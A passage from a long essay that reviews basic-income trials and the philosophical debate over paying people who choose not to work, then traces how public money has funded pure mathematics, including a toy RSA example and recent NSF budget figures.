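A payment to everyone can noticeably increase local shops' sales, and the new customers may create jobs that offset any fall in people's willingness to work. A thousand recipients scattered over 19 counties are too few to have this effect.

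In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly pays whole villages. The study sample was 14,474 households in 295 villages, including 100 control villages (J-PAL, *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*). GiveDirectly promised adults in some of the other villages about 75 cents a day for 12 years. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues found in *Universal Basic Income* (2023) that people in villages with a UBI worked as much as before but moved from wage jobs into businesses of their own. These villages had more businesses, and the businesses earned more. The pandemic later wiped out the extra income from new businesses outside farming, though recipients were still somewhat less hungry and depressed than the control group.

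Seventy-five cents a day is too little to live on without working, but it can help someone stock a small shop where the neighbours have money to spend. American recipients became more interested in starting a business, but Vivalt and colleagues found no clear rise in the number who did. The new businesses were small. Some recipients printed T-shirts or bought a vending machine for their apartment block.

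Alaska has paid a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Peck (2023), in *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?*, puts it at around $2,000 a person, or an average of $3,900 a household. Every resident gets it, so the state has no control group. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, instead compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before the dividend began. They found no effect on employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%.

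Alaska's dividend may lead some people to work less while creating work for others when residents spend it. This would explain why employment held up better in industries that serve local customers than in those that sell elsewhere. Alaska is the best evidence on a permanent universal payment, but the payment is only a sixth of $12,000 a year, and oil funds it, so residents' taxes did not rise.

### A lifelong payment

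People might respond more strongly to a lifelong payment than to a three-year one, because leaving a career is risky if the money will soon stop. Lottery winners are a rough test of this, since they keep the money for good. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research, including several American and Swedish studies in which between 85% and 89% of winners kept working. The average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one of the American ones. At 4% interest, a UBI of $12,000 a year for 40 years is worth about $240,000 today, less than either average prize, so if UBI recipients behave like lottery winners, most will keep working.

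Many Swedish lottery winners used the money to take a few weeks of unpaid leave or work shorter hours. But most lottery winners already had a career when they won. Someone who receives a UBI from the age of 18 might never start one, and neither the lottery studies nor the trials can test that.

### What no trial has tested

Nobody has tried a permanent payment to everyone, funded by tax, in an economy short of jobs, and each of these features could change how people respond.

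Participants in the American trial gained $12,000 a year, but under the tax-funded UBI in the earlier example, the middle fifth of adults would gain only $3,600 and the richest two fifths would lose money. Most people would therefore have less reason to cut back on work than the trial's participants did. But the 12.7% tax would make extra work less attractive.

The closest tests of both effects together are four negative income tax experiments that the US government ran between 1968 and 1980. Vivalt and colleagues note that recipients were not properly randomised, many dropped out and some misreported their income. Growiec and colleagues favour funding a UBI with taxes on capital. That would add no new tax on wages, so the recent cash trials would be a closer guide.

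The American trial took place while pay for low-wage workers was rising fast and employers wanted staff. If jobs were so scarce that ten people competed for each one, someone who quit would make room for another worker, and society would lose little output. But anyone who quit might find it much harder to return to work, so some people might keep jobs they would have left in better times.

Attitudes to work could also change once everyone had an income without working. Linek (2020), in *Time Use with Basic Income*, found no sign of this in a German survey experiment. People planned much the same changes to their week whether they imagined a basic income for everyone or only for themselves. But it is hard for people to predict how they would behave after everyone else's habits had changed.

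### Where the time went

In the American trial, participants recorded their days on a phone app in 15-minute steps. Recipients worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the control group and spent that time mostly on leisure, and some of it on travel other than commuting. Vivalt and colleagues can rule out even small changes in the time spent on childcare, exercise, job search or self-improvement. They found no significant effect on education, though recipients in their twenties may have studied more and older ones, if anything, studied less.

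*Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller breakdown for Germany, based on surveys in which people estimated their weekly hours.

| Activity | Control group, hours a week | Difference for recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 47.9 | +1.2 |
| Entertainment | 18.1 | −0.3 |
| Time with a partner | 11.8 | +1.7 |
| Time with friends | 8.5 | +1.3 |
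| Chores | 7.3 | −0.1 |
| Time with family | 6.1 | +0.8 |
| Education | 4.2 | +0.3 |
| Sport | 3.8 | +0.1 |
| Volunteering | 0.9 | +0.4 |

Only the increase in time with friends is clearly not due to chance. The differences add up to about five and a half hours, four times the drop in working hours, so people probably counted some hours twice, such as an evening out with both a partner and friends. Even if the figures are taken at face value, people spent only about 40 minutes more a week on study and volunteering combined.

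People expect unconditional payments to lead them to volunteer and study more, but a German trial did not clearly show either effect. Linek surveyed 72,134 people, all registered with the campaign group that later paid for the trial. Those who imagined receiving €1,500 a month planned to work 2.5 hours a week less, volunteer 32% more, spend 12% more time on education and spend less time on hobbies than those who imagined no payment. In the trial, volunteering rose by 40% and education by 7%, but both started from such low levels that neither increase is distinguishable from zero.

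None of this settles Russell's guess that at least one person in a hundred would use free time for something of public importance. If one recipient in every hundred took up number theory for 20 hours a week, the average across all recipients would rise by only 12 minutes a week. That would be one person in the German trial and ten in the American one, whose hours might appear in the diaries as leisure. Researchers would have to look for such people individually, and in these trials they didn't. They also didn't select people with any training in research, whereas Ireland's payment to artists went to people already committed to creative work.

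In the trials, a basic income didn't turn the typical recipient into a student or a volunteer. The Finnish researchers interviewed 81 recipients, some of whom had taken up voluntary work or informal care. Helena Blomberg-Kroll, who led the interviews, concluded that the money seemed to increase activity among people who were already active, but did not solve the problems of those in difficult circumstances. This is weak evidence because the interviews had no control group. Still, it suggests that a UBI would do more for an amateur mathematician who is short of time than for someone who has never opened a mathematics book.

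The American results are slightly more encouraging on one point. The drop in work came mostly from a few people not having a job, which gave them up to 40 extra hours a week each. That is enough for serious research if any of them want to do it, while an extra hour or two a week is of little use for proving a theorem.

### Whether the money made people happier

In Germany, Bohmann and colleagues measured the wellbeing of people given money without conditions, using an index of mental health, purpose and life satisfaction. The index rose by 0.38 standard deviations relative to the control group, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of that group to above 65% of it. The gain was still 0.36 standard deviations 18 months after the payments ended. In Illinois and Texas, wellbeing improved in the first year and then returned to the control group's level.

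Bohmann and colleagues think the difference arose mainly because German recipients lived alone and controlled all the money, while the American payment went into households averaging three people. The German recipients saved more than a third of the money. They also started from a better position, since 94% were working, compared with 58% of the Americans, and nearly all Germans have health insurance. These explanations are plausible, but no trial has tested them against each other.

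The recipients' satisfaction with their income faded while the other gains lasted, which suggests they weren't just giving cheerful answers out of gratitude. Recipients in the Finnish survey also reported better wellbeing, but that result is easier to doubt because only 31% of them and 20% of the control group responded.

### Living without work

Most recipients in these trials had jobs or could look for one. People who already live without paid work may be a better comparison for a future with little of it. Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed studies of the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses, but left out the basic income trials.

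Losing a job harms people more than the lost income explains. Their life satisfaction and mental health decline, and the damage can persist after they find work again. In a Danish study of plant closures, the risk of death was 79% higher in the year people lost their jobs and still 11% higher 20 years later, despite Denmark's generous welfare state. But unemployed people's average day-to-day mood is about the same as that of people with jobs, probably because many people don't enjoy working.

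Retirees have no job either, yet over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. Chan and colleagues attribute much of the difference between retirees and the unemployed to choice. The 20% to 30% of retirees who feel they were forced out fare more like the unemployed. Similarly, one study found that mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job had the poorest wellbeing, lower even than that of mothers who worked for the money but would rather have been at home.

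The evidence on choice is weaker than it looks, because illness often forces people to retire and also makes them unhappy. The studies adjust for health, but probably not perfectly. Stigma also matters, since the unemployed Germans who became happier when they retired had much the same income and daily routine as before.

Work also provides things that a payment does not. The psychologist Marie Jahoda listed a structure to the day, social contact, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. Her critic David Fryer thought that unemployment harms people mostly through lack of money, which stops them from planning their lives. In an Australian study that compared the two theories, financial strain was the best predictor of unemployed people's wellbeing, but status, structure and purpose also mattered.

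Chan and colleagues conclude that purely material measures such as UBI are "valuable but highly insufficient". That seems right for people displaced by AI, though the non-material benefits of work may not be hard to replace. Among older people, an hour or two of volunteering a week is enough for measurable gains. Chan and colleagues also warn that people who depend on the state for their living can lose the power to object when it changes the terms. When Gulf governments cut subsidies after oil prices fell in the 2010s, they often answered protests with repression. Guaranteed government jobs carry this danger as much as a UBI does.

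A UBI gives people more freedom to leave their jobs, but people who are laid off still haven't chosen to stop working. The bank clerk would have less financial strain but might still feel useless, especially if the neighbours all went to work. If most of them had lost their jobs too, the stigma would probably be weaker, since studies in Britain find that unemployment hurts less where more people are out of work. A mathematician who quits a teaching job to prove theorems on a basic income is much like a willing retiree. One whose university dismisses them because AI can prove the theorems has the same income and free time, but is more likely to be miserable.

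## Should people who choose not to work be paid?

A small payment to people who choose not to work is fairly easy to defend, because part of a country's wealth comes from nature or from earlier generations, and nobody alive earned it. A payment large enough to live on is harder to defend while other people have to work to produce it. That objection weakens if machines do the work, but so does the best-known argument for such a payment, which treats scarce jobs as common property.

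### Rawls and the surfers

In 1971 Hawaii made newcomers wait a year before they could claim welfare. State senator Wadsworth Yee said, "There must be no parasites in paradise." The rule targeted "welfare hippies", who came for the beaches and the fairly generous benefits.

The political philosopher John Rawls reached a similar view while filling a gap in his own theory. He held that economic inequalities are unjust unless they make the worst-off as well off as possible. He measured how well off people are by "primary goods" such as income and wealth, which are useful whatever a person wants from life. By this measure, a surfer who never works is among the worst-off, so society would have to arrange its economy for the surfer's benefit.

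In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) suggested closing the gap by counting leisure as a primary good. If the standard working day is eight hours, a worker has 16 hours of leisure and a surfer who doesn't work has 24. Rawls stipulated that the extra eight hours are worth as much as all the primary goods of the worst-off full-time worker. If that worker earns $30,000 a year, the surfer already has the equivalent in free time and "must find a way to support themselves".

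Rawls chose this value rather than deriving it. If the worker's pay doubled to $60,000, the surfer's free time would also count for twice as much, even though the surfer's day would be the same. Rawls also wrote in *Justice as Fairness* (2001) that if leisure counts, society must make sure that "opportunities for fruitful work are generally available". His argument therefore applies to someone who turns work down, but not to a graduate whom nobody will hire.

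### Scarce jobs as common property

In *Why Surfers Should Be Fed*, the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs (1991) defends paying people who choose to surf rather than work. He imagines two equally talented people, Crazy, who works hard for a high income, and Lazy, who prefers free time. Each starts with an equal plot of land, but Crazy wants to farm both. If each plot is worth $5,000 a year in rent, Crazy could pay $10,000 to use both, and each of them could receive a $5,000 grant. Lazy would then have an income without working, in return for giving up an equal share of the land.

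Land and inheritances would not fund much. Van Parijs put bequests and gifts at 10% to 15% of national income. A UBI of $12,000 for every American adult would cost about 10% of GDP, so the government would have to take most of what people leave to their heirs, and people would respond by saving less. He later described the UBI that these sources could support as between "the pathetically low" and "the frankly negligible". So he added jobs. The British political theorist Stuart White reconstructed the argument in *Liberal Equality, Exploitation, and the Case for an Unconditional Basic Income* (1997). With the claim about jobs written out, it goes as follows:

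1. Everyone should have an equal opportunity to pursue the life they think good.
2. People of equal ability therefore have a right to equal shares of external wealth, meaning resources other than their own talents.
3. Each person may take this share as an income with no conditions attached.
4. External wealth consists of natural resources, inheritances and gifts, and also jobs if there are too few of them.
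5. In at least some rich countries, an equal share of all this would be enough, or nearly enough, to live on.
6. In those countries, everyone therefore has a right to an unconditional income at about that level.

Jobs are scarce in this sense when employers pay more than they need to to fill them. They may pay more because replacing trained staff is expensive, which gives existing workers bargaining power, or because better-paid people work harder. Suppose ten equally qualified people compete for eight jobs that pay $60,000 a year, and that everyone who wanted a job could have one if the wage were $45,000. Each jobholder then gets an extra $15,000 a year just for having one of the eight jobs, which Van Parijs calls an employment rent. Taxing all of this rent and sharing it equally would give each of the ten people $12,000.

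The Dutch philosopher Gijs van Donselaar objects that Lazy has no use for the land and profits only because Crazy wants it. If Lazy had never existed, Crazy would have farmed both plots without paying anyone. In *The Right to Exploit* (2009), van Donselaar calls such an income parasitic. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who supports basic income, replies in *Who Exploits Who* (2006) that people can have non-commercial interests in a resource. Lazy might want the land left wild, for example, and would lose something when Crazy ploughed it. This is a good reply for land and beaches but less convincing for jobs, because a surfer who would never take an office job loses nothing when someone else does.

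### The reciprocity objection

The reciprocity objection is that people have no right to share in what others produce if they could contribute and choose not to. White's version is persuasive because it requires so little. He asks everyone who can work to do "one's bit", a decent minimum of socially useful work, with allowances for disability and for how intense the work is. He doesn't require people to put in as much as they take out, which would penalise those with less valuable talents. A cleaner and a surgeon can both meet the minimum with the same number of hours, although the surgeon earns far more.

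White also concedes part of Van Parijs's case. Nobody made natural resources, so an equal share of their value carries little or no duty to work. He extends this to some machines. In his example, five people arrive on an island where an earlier group has died and left its machines behind. If one of the five takes a fifth of the machines' value and declines to work, that person is not living off the labour of the other four.

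White thinks jobs differ from external wealth because they exist only where people cooperate, and because a wage gives the jobholder access to what other people produce. He would therefore share employment rents only among people who are willing to contribute. He accepts that everyone may claim an equal share of external wealth, but thinks some of that share should come with conditions. The unconditional part is too small to live on.

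In *Reconsidering the reciprocity objection to unconditional basic income*, Lister (2020) strengthens the objection further. If the duty to work came only from accepting benefits, people could escape it by declining them. Lister argues that reciprocity must instead limit what people owe each other, so that they have a duty to share only with those willing to do their part. On this view, the four islanders who work may owe the fifth nothing, even from the inherited machines. But the four didn't make the machines either, so it is unclear why they should set the terms.

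### Replies, and White's change of mind

Modern societies already let some people live without working. An heir with $1 million invested at 4%, for example, receives $40,000 a year. Widerquist argues in *Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income* (1999) that if people who don't work shouldn't eat, the rule must apply to owners of wealth too. The rule is applied inconsistently, but a government could fix that by taxing away large inheritances instead of paying people who don't work. Under such a tax, Darwin, whose family's wealth supported his research, would have needed a job.

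Another reply is that too few people would stop working for the system to collapse. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster thought workers would resent people who lived without contributing. Robert van der Veen answered that much of this resentment comes from the thought that the system would collapse if everyone did the same, and that a UBI set at a sustainable level is too modest to tempt everyone. The cash trials, in which most people kept working, support him. But a bus passenger who doesn't pay is unfair to the others even if the bus keeps running, so this reply addresses the fear of collapse but not the complaint about fairness.

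Van Parijs has a related problem because he wants the highest payment that the economy can sustain, which depends on enough people wanting to work. *Should surfers be ostracized* (Birnbaum, 2011) examines his reliance on a shared work ethos. Such an ethos fits badly with neutrality between ways of life, because it favours working over surfing even though the government would pay people who do either.

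Others accept that people ought to contribute but would still pay those who don't. Sticker (2025), in *Kant on Being a Useful Member of the World and Universal Basic Income*, argues that the duty to be useful is an ethical duty, which nobody else may enforce. Brian Barry thought the charge of exploitation was a good reason to reject the highest sustainable UBI, but he thought the benefits of a subsistence-level UBI outweighed it.

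White himself moved towards this side. In 2003 he proposed a compromise that would let people draw perhaps £20,000 over a working life, and at most £8,000 in any year, without looking for work. This would have supported an amateur mathematician for two and a half years. In *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income* (2006), he concluded that three arguments together make "a powerful reply" to the objection. A UBI may prevent more unfairness than it causes, for instance by making it easier to leave an abusive employer. It also pays carers and others whose contributions now go unpaid. And some of the money comes from inherited assets, as on the island. White still thought justice might give other reasons for attaching conditions.

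### A mathematician in the surfer's place

Suppose someone living on the UBI spends 50 hours a week on number theory instead of surfing. It makes little difference that mathematics is hard work, since surfing is strenuous too. White gives more weight to intense work only if it is socially useful, so effort at something nobody needs doesn't count, however strenuous it is.

It matters more whether anyone else benefits. In *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns define work as activity that meets other people's needs, whether or not it is paid. Housework counts, but going for a jog doesn't. They also count making ice cream, so the needs can be slight. By that standard, publishing a theorem that other mathematicians use or enjoy would count, but writing a proof and never sharing it would not. A surfer who teaches beginners would also qualify.

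Work is hard to define. In a passage that the website For Work / Against Work quotes, Van Parijs asks whether it includes cleaning a client's shoes, one's children's, one's own or one's doll's. A mathematician who answers an engineer's question is doing something like cleaning a client's shoes. One who studies a puzzle of their own invention may be closer to cleaning a doll's, but number theory looked much like that in 1940, decades before cryptographers needed it. Also, most attempts at hard problems fail. A drug company pays its chemists for failed attempts because it judged beforehand that they were worth making, but nobody makes that judgement for an amateur.

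The mathematician has two better answers to the objection. One is to contribute in another way, such as tutoring for part of the week. White asks only for a decent minimum contribution, and a UBI would make it easier to live on part-time pay. People who applied for university posts and were turned down can also answer that they wanted one of the scarce jobs, so they have a claim on its rent that van Donselaar's objection doesn't apply to.

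### Participation income

A participation income is a basic income paid only to people who make some recognised social contribution, paid or unpaid. The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed it in *The Case for a Participation Income* (1996), mainly for political reasons. UBI had supporters in every party but had not come close to being introduced, and he thought its lack of conditions was the obstacle. The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Boston Review*, also doubts that voters will ever accept "something for nothing".

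Atkinson's list covers people who are employed, self-employed, sick, disabled, retired, or unemployed and available for work. It also includes carers and people in "approved" education, training or voluntary work. Without higher tax rates, the payment would have been only £18.25 a week in 1992. Raising the basic rate of income tax from 25% to 35% and the higher rate to 50% would have roughly doubled it.

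Unpaid research is not on the list. A doctoral student would presumably qualify through education, but someone doing the same mathematics alone at home would need an official to approve it as voluntary work. That person could instead register as available for work, but might then have to take a job. The law professors Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott, who favour giving every young adult $80,000 without conditions, point out that such lines can be arbitrary. A grant restricted to worthy purposes might cover divinity school as "education" but not a stay in Buddhist monasteries, because that would be "travel".

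Whoever approved the research would need some idea of what society lacks. Pérez-Muñoz argues in *Participation Income and the Provision of Socially Valuable Activities* that a participation income could meet unmet social needs better than a UBI. If officials used it to meet those needs, they would probably put care for the elderly well ahead of number theory. A panel of mathematicians would approve more mathematics, but it would resemble the committee of eminent judges that Russell wanted to avoid.

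De Wispelaere and Stirton (2007), in *The Public Administration Case Against Participation Income*, argue that a participation income cannot be inclusive, demanding and cheap to run all at once. If officials accept anyone who claims to do research, the surfer will claim it too. If they accept only a few easily verified activities, the amateur mathematician gets nothing. If they accept research and check it properly, they have to pay someone to read the notebooks. Software can check a formal proof, but an official would still have to judge whether the result was worth having and whether the applicant did the work.

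All this effort would exclude very few people. The Citizen's Income Trust cites Torry's calculation that Atkinson's criteria would leave out only 1.2% of the British population. Atkinson's own figures also suggest a small number. He estimated that if everyone else changed their behaviour to qualify, the payment would fall only from £18.25 to £17.75. The condition would save almost no money, so the main reason to have it is that voters might like it.

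### When machines do the work

Rawls's argument against supporting the surfers fails if there is little work to do, because it assumes that fruitful work is available. And if nobody works a standard day, the surfer has no more leisure than anyone else and is again among the worst-off. If the standard day instead fell to two hours, a surfer who skipped those two hours would, oddly, still lose the whole claim to support, because Rawls treats the leisure gained by skipping a standard day as equal to everything the worst-off worker has.

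White's objection weakens more gradually. Suppose 100 adults once worked 40 hours a week each, and machines now do 90% of that work. An equal share of what remains is four hours a week, so the mathematician still owes some work but could easily do it. If the remaining jobs are pleasant and well paid, people who choose not to compete for them help those who want them.

But the remaining work may be the kind people avoid. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns expect machines to take over tasks such as cleaning and cooking, but not the parts of caring for children and old people that require real empathy. They argue that justice would require people to share this work equally. They also think social contribution would matter less to people's self-respect once society no longer depended on nearly everyone's work.

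They also argue that building a house for fun is a game if robots would build it anyway, so it is no longer a social contribution. By the same reasoning, proving a theorem that AI could prove on request would be a game too, unless people gain something from a human proof that they can't get from a machine's. But when so little work is needed, a mathematician could meet the obligation to contribute with a few hours of care work a week, and would hardly need to show that the mathematics is useful.

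The loss of work also changes the argument from job rents. The table continues the example of ten people and jobs that pay $60,000. The lower wages in the second column are assumptions.

| Jobs for ten people | Wage at which everyone who wanted a job could have one | Rent per job | Equal share for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $45,000 | $15,000 | $12,000 |
| 4 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $12,000 |
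| 1 | $0 | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| 0 | None | None | $0 |

As jobs disappear, the rents don't fall at first, because people value each remaining job more. But even if people would do the last job for nothing, so that its whole wage is rent, that wage can't provide ten people with $12,000 each. The rents would probably vanish before only one job is left, because in Restrepo's model AI also limits what a job can pay.

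The claim to an income would then have to rest on the machines and the knowledge that went into them. This fits the rest of Van Parijs's argument, since machines are external wealth, and they would produce far more than land and inheritances do now. White's island example also supports this claim. But the islanders' machines came from people who had died, whereas living people are building today's AI systems, and companies replace their chips every few years. Van Parijs counts wealth as common when its owner gives it away or dies. A founder who builds an AI company at 30 and lives to 90 could therefore keep most of it for 60 years. During that time, others would have a claim only on the land, the minerals and whatever share of its value came from earlier generations' knowledge. Proposals for universal basic capital would give others a share sooner, so they need another argument.

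By then, the people objecting to the payment would mostly be owners, not workers. If machines do all the work, the owners could not complain that the surfer lives off their labour, but they could say that the machines belong to them. Widerquist uses reciprocity against them. He argues that owners of natural resources owe the rest of society compensation, because property rights oblige everyone else to keep off those resources. His argument is strongest for the land, energy and minerals that AI needs. It is weaker for the software, because the people excluded from using it would not have had it if nobody had written it.

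## Why has public money paid for pure mathematics, and is it still doing so?

Governments have paid for pure mathematics mainly because they needed people to teach it, and because some of it proved useful in ways no company would have paid for in advance. The United States still pays for it. Congress has kept the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF) roughly level, but the NSF is making far fewer mathematics grants, and the Trump administration wants to cut the agency's spending on mathematics and the physical sciences by two thirds.

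### Patrons, academies and teaching posts

For most of history, mathematicians who earned an income did so through other work or a ruler's patronage. Archimedes advised King Hiero II, the Abbasid caliphs supported al-Khwarizmi, and the Medici supported Galileo, as Barak recounts in his Windows on Theory essay. Barak also lists Newton's post at the Royal Mint among scientists' day jobs, but Newton did most of his great work as a Cambridge professor and moved to the Mint only in 1696, nine years after publishing the *Principia*.

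In sixteenth-century Italy, mathematicians won posts by beating rivals at solving equations. A formula for cubic equations gave them an advantage only while their rivals didn't know it, so they kept such formulas secret. Scipione del Ferro solved one type of cubic around 1515, but the method was not published until 1545.

Academies weakened this motive for secrecy by paying people who published. The Paris academy, founded in 1666, gave its leading members pensions. The Royal Society in London paid no pensions and charged its fellows a subscription. The academies in St Petersburg and Berlin employed Leonhard Euler for most of his career and expected services in return, such as work on maps of Russia and advice on a Prussian state lottery.

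In the nineteenth century, German universities made research part of a professor's job. Carl Jacobi, whom the Prussian state paid to teach at Königsberg, complained in an 1830 letter that Joseph Fourier thought the main purpose of mathematics was to be useful to the public. Jacobi thought its only purpose was "the honour of the human mind".

Many mathematicians still work under this arrangement. Suppose a state university hires a mathematician for $120,000 a year to teach calculus to engineers, and she spends half her time teaching and half on research. Taxpayers and students then fund $60,000 of research a year, although no official has approved any particular project. Barak points out that the university mostly lets other mathematicians judge the quality of the research.

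Teaching jobs support research in pure mathematics only as long as universities want the same people to teach and do research. *Are University Budget Cuts Becoming A Threat to Mathematics?* (2024) argues that undergraduate teaching made mathematics departments essential to American universities, but that some universities no longer assume they are essential. In September 2023, West Virginia University's board voted to close its graduate programs in mathematics. In 2021, the University of Leicester in England decided to end its research in pure mathematics and concentrate on fields such as AI and data science, while still teaching pure mathematics to undergraduates.

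### Flexner, Hardy and Bush

Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made a famous case for research driven by curiosity in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939). His main example was radio. Guglielmo Marconi was usually given the credit, but Flexner gave it to James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz, who had discovered how electromagnetic waves behave without caring how they might be used. He admitted that letting scholars follow their curiosity would waste some money and support a few harmless cranks. He also thought that a mathematical truth, like a symphony, needs no practical use to justify it. But Flexner was spending money that a department-store family had chosen to give, while a government has to answer to taxpayers who had no such choice.

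In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), Hardy defended pure mathematics as a creative art and said he had never done anything useful. He also repeated an earlier remark that if mathematicians are wasting their lives, the waste of a few university dons is no great catastrophe. This argument about cost still has some force, since NSF's mathematics division costs each American about 73 cents a year, but a low cost does not by itself justify public funding.

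In his 1945 report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, called scientific progress an "essential key" to security, health, jobs, living standards and "our cultural progress". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, quotes the passage in *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026). Bush also argued that private money would leave some important areas of science with too little support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, Congress created NSF in 1950 to promote science, advance "the national health, prosperity, and welfare" and secure the national defense, with no mention of culture.

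Mathematicians tend to give other reasons for choosing their work. An essay in Boston Review quotes Pierre Deligne, one of the most honoured living mathematicians, who chose the career when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing". Taxpayers can still benefit from a theorem, whatever the mathematician's motives were.

### Why companies pay for too little

The economists Richard Nelson, in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1962, explained why companies spend too little on basic research. Suppose a theorem would cost $200,000 to prove and would save each of 100 companies $5,000. The theorem is worth proving because the total saving is $500,000, but no company would spend $200,000 to save itself $5,000.

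A company could try to prove the theorem and sell it to the others. But once it publishes the proof, the others can use the result for free, because American law does not allow patents on theorems. If it keeps the proof secret, customers can't judge what the result is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to buy it. Charging for the theorem also wastes some of its value, because a company that would save only $1,000 by using it will not pay a $3,000 fee, even though letting it do so would cost nobody anything.

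Uncertainty makes this worse, since nobody knows in advance whether a proof exists or who will find it useful. Nelson observed that a large company with many products is more likely to be able to use an unexpected discovery, which helps explain why AT&T could afford the basic research at Bell Labs.

A government can solve the problem by taxing each of the 100 companies $2,000, paying for the theorem and giving it away. Each company is then $3,000 better off.

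This is a good argument for funding some research, but it does not establish how much to spend or which research to fund. It does not justify paying for a theorem that never saves anyone anything. It also gives each country a reason to let others pay, because a Belgian company can use an American theorem for free. A common reply is that a country needs trained people to understand and use foreign discoveries, and people get this training by doing research. This reply is more convincing for mathematics close to engineering than for the most abstract branches.

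Companies also fund more basic research than they used to, and Kratsios shows that their funding now rivals the federal government's. But his figures cover all the sciences, so we can infer little from them about who would pay for number theory.

### From Euler's theorem to encryption

The usual example of a practical use for number theory is public-key encryption, which allows an online shop to publish a key that anyone can use to lock a message but only the shop can unlock. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised the best-known method, RSA, at MIT in 1977. With very small numbers, it works like this:

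1. The shop chooses two prime numbers, 3 and 11. It multiplies them to get 33, and also works out (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20.
2. It chooses 7 as its public key and 3 as its secret key, because 7 × 3 = 21, which is one more than 20. It publishes the numbers 33 and 7. (The secret key matches one of the primes only by coincidence.)
3. A customer who wants to send the number 4 calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, which is 16.
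4. The shop calculates 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message.

A theorem that Euler published in 1763 guarantees that the last step recovers the message. An eavesdropper who knows 33 and 7 can easily find the secret key by splitting 33 into 3 and 11. But real keys use primes of around 300 digits, and the method relies on nobody being able to split their product quickly.

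The example fits Nelson and Arrow's argument well. Euler was on the Prussian academy's payroll in 1763, and NSF and the US Navy supported the work at MIT. MIT patented the encryption method but paid nothing to use Euler's theorem. No company would have waited 214 years for a return. Even a government should give little weight to benefits so far away. At an interest rate of 4%, a benefit of $1 trillion in 1977 was worth only about $226 million in 1763, which is less than NSF's mathematics division now spends in a year.

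The main objection is that people pick this example because it worked. Number theorists have also proved thousands of theorems that nobody has ever used, so one success doesn't show that pure mathematics is a good investment. A fair test would compare the cost of all pure mathematics with all its benefits.

It is also unclear how much credit the earlier research deserves. The mathematics in RSA is simple enough for an undergraduate course, so cryptographers might have worked it out when they needed it. But they might never have thought of the method if they hadn't already known the theorem. Later encryption methods use harder mathematics, such as elliptic curves, which number theorists had studied for generations before anyone proposed using them for encryption in 1985.

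Barak answers the hindsight objection by saying that nobody can predict which research will turn out to be useful. That is a good reason to spread money over many fields, including some that look useless, but it isn't a reason to prefer a budget of $250 million to one of $100 million.

### What the United States pays now

NSF is one of the main federal funders of university mathematics. Its grants mostly pay for things that a professor's salary doesn't, such as conferences, workshops and support for young researchers. Most of this funding now comes through one call for proposals, *MPS Mathematical Sciences Research Programs*, which offers $200 million for 400 to 600 awards, an average of roughly $330,000 to $500,000 each.

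The budget of the National Science Foundation's (NSF) mathematics division rose from $219 million in 2013 to about $248 million in the mid-2020s, according to *FY26 NIH, NSF, and AHRQ Budget Developments* (Pierson, 2025). Prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the division lost around 15% of its purchasing power. The administration then asked Congress to cut the division's budget to $56.8 million for fiscal 2026. Congress rejected the proposed cuts to NSF as a whole, according to George Mason University.

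The administration has tried again for 2027. The second row of the table comes from White House budget tables (2026), and the other rows come from the Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026).

| Budget | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, total | $8,826 million | $8,750 million | $3,963 million |
| NSF, mathematical and physical sciences | $1,562 million | $1,324 million (estimate) | $515 million |
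| NSF graduate research fellowships | $433 million | $285 million | $246.5 million |
| National Endowment for the Humanities, research programs | $17.5 million | $17.5 million | $0 |

Mathematics could lose more than the second row shows, because that row includes telescopes and other large facilities, which would be cut less. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) would cut the directorate's infrastructure by 40% but its research by 75%, and mathematicians depend almost entirely on the research money. A 75% cut would leave the mathematics division with about $62 million.

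Unlike the House, Senate appropriators have proposed a modest increase for the NSF. Congress faces a funding deadline of December 11, 2026. *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* (McKenzie, 2026) describes the White House's side of the dispute.

NSF's mathematics grants have fallen even without these budget cuts. By May 21, 2025, it had awarded $32 million, compared with an average of $113 million by that date over the previous ten years, according to Scientific American's *Math Is Quietly in Crisis over NSF Funding Cuts*. NSF had also revoked more than $14 million in promised funding. It withdrew support for one research symposium four business days before it was due to begin. The American Mathematical Society offered $1 million in emergency grants.

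The May figure probably exaggerates the loss for the whole year. The White House tables show that the directorate spent $1,562 million in fiscal 2025, slightly more than NSF had planned, so it must have caught up over the summer. But the number of grants stayed low. With less than a month of fiscal 2026 left, NSF had made over 30% fewer mathematics grants than its average for 2021 to 2024, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Some of the remaining grants may be larger, but that doesn't help mathematicians who don't receive one. AIP also reports that NSF plans 2,100 research grants across all fields for 2027, down from 5,800 in 2025, while raising their average size by only 14%.

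Britain has been an unreliable funder too. In January 2020 its government promised an extra £300 million for the mathematical sciences over five years, and mathematicians later complained that less than half had arrived.

### Fewer doctoral places

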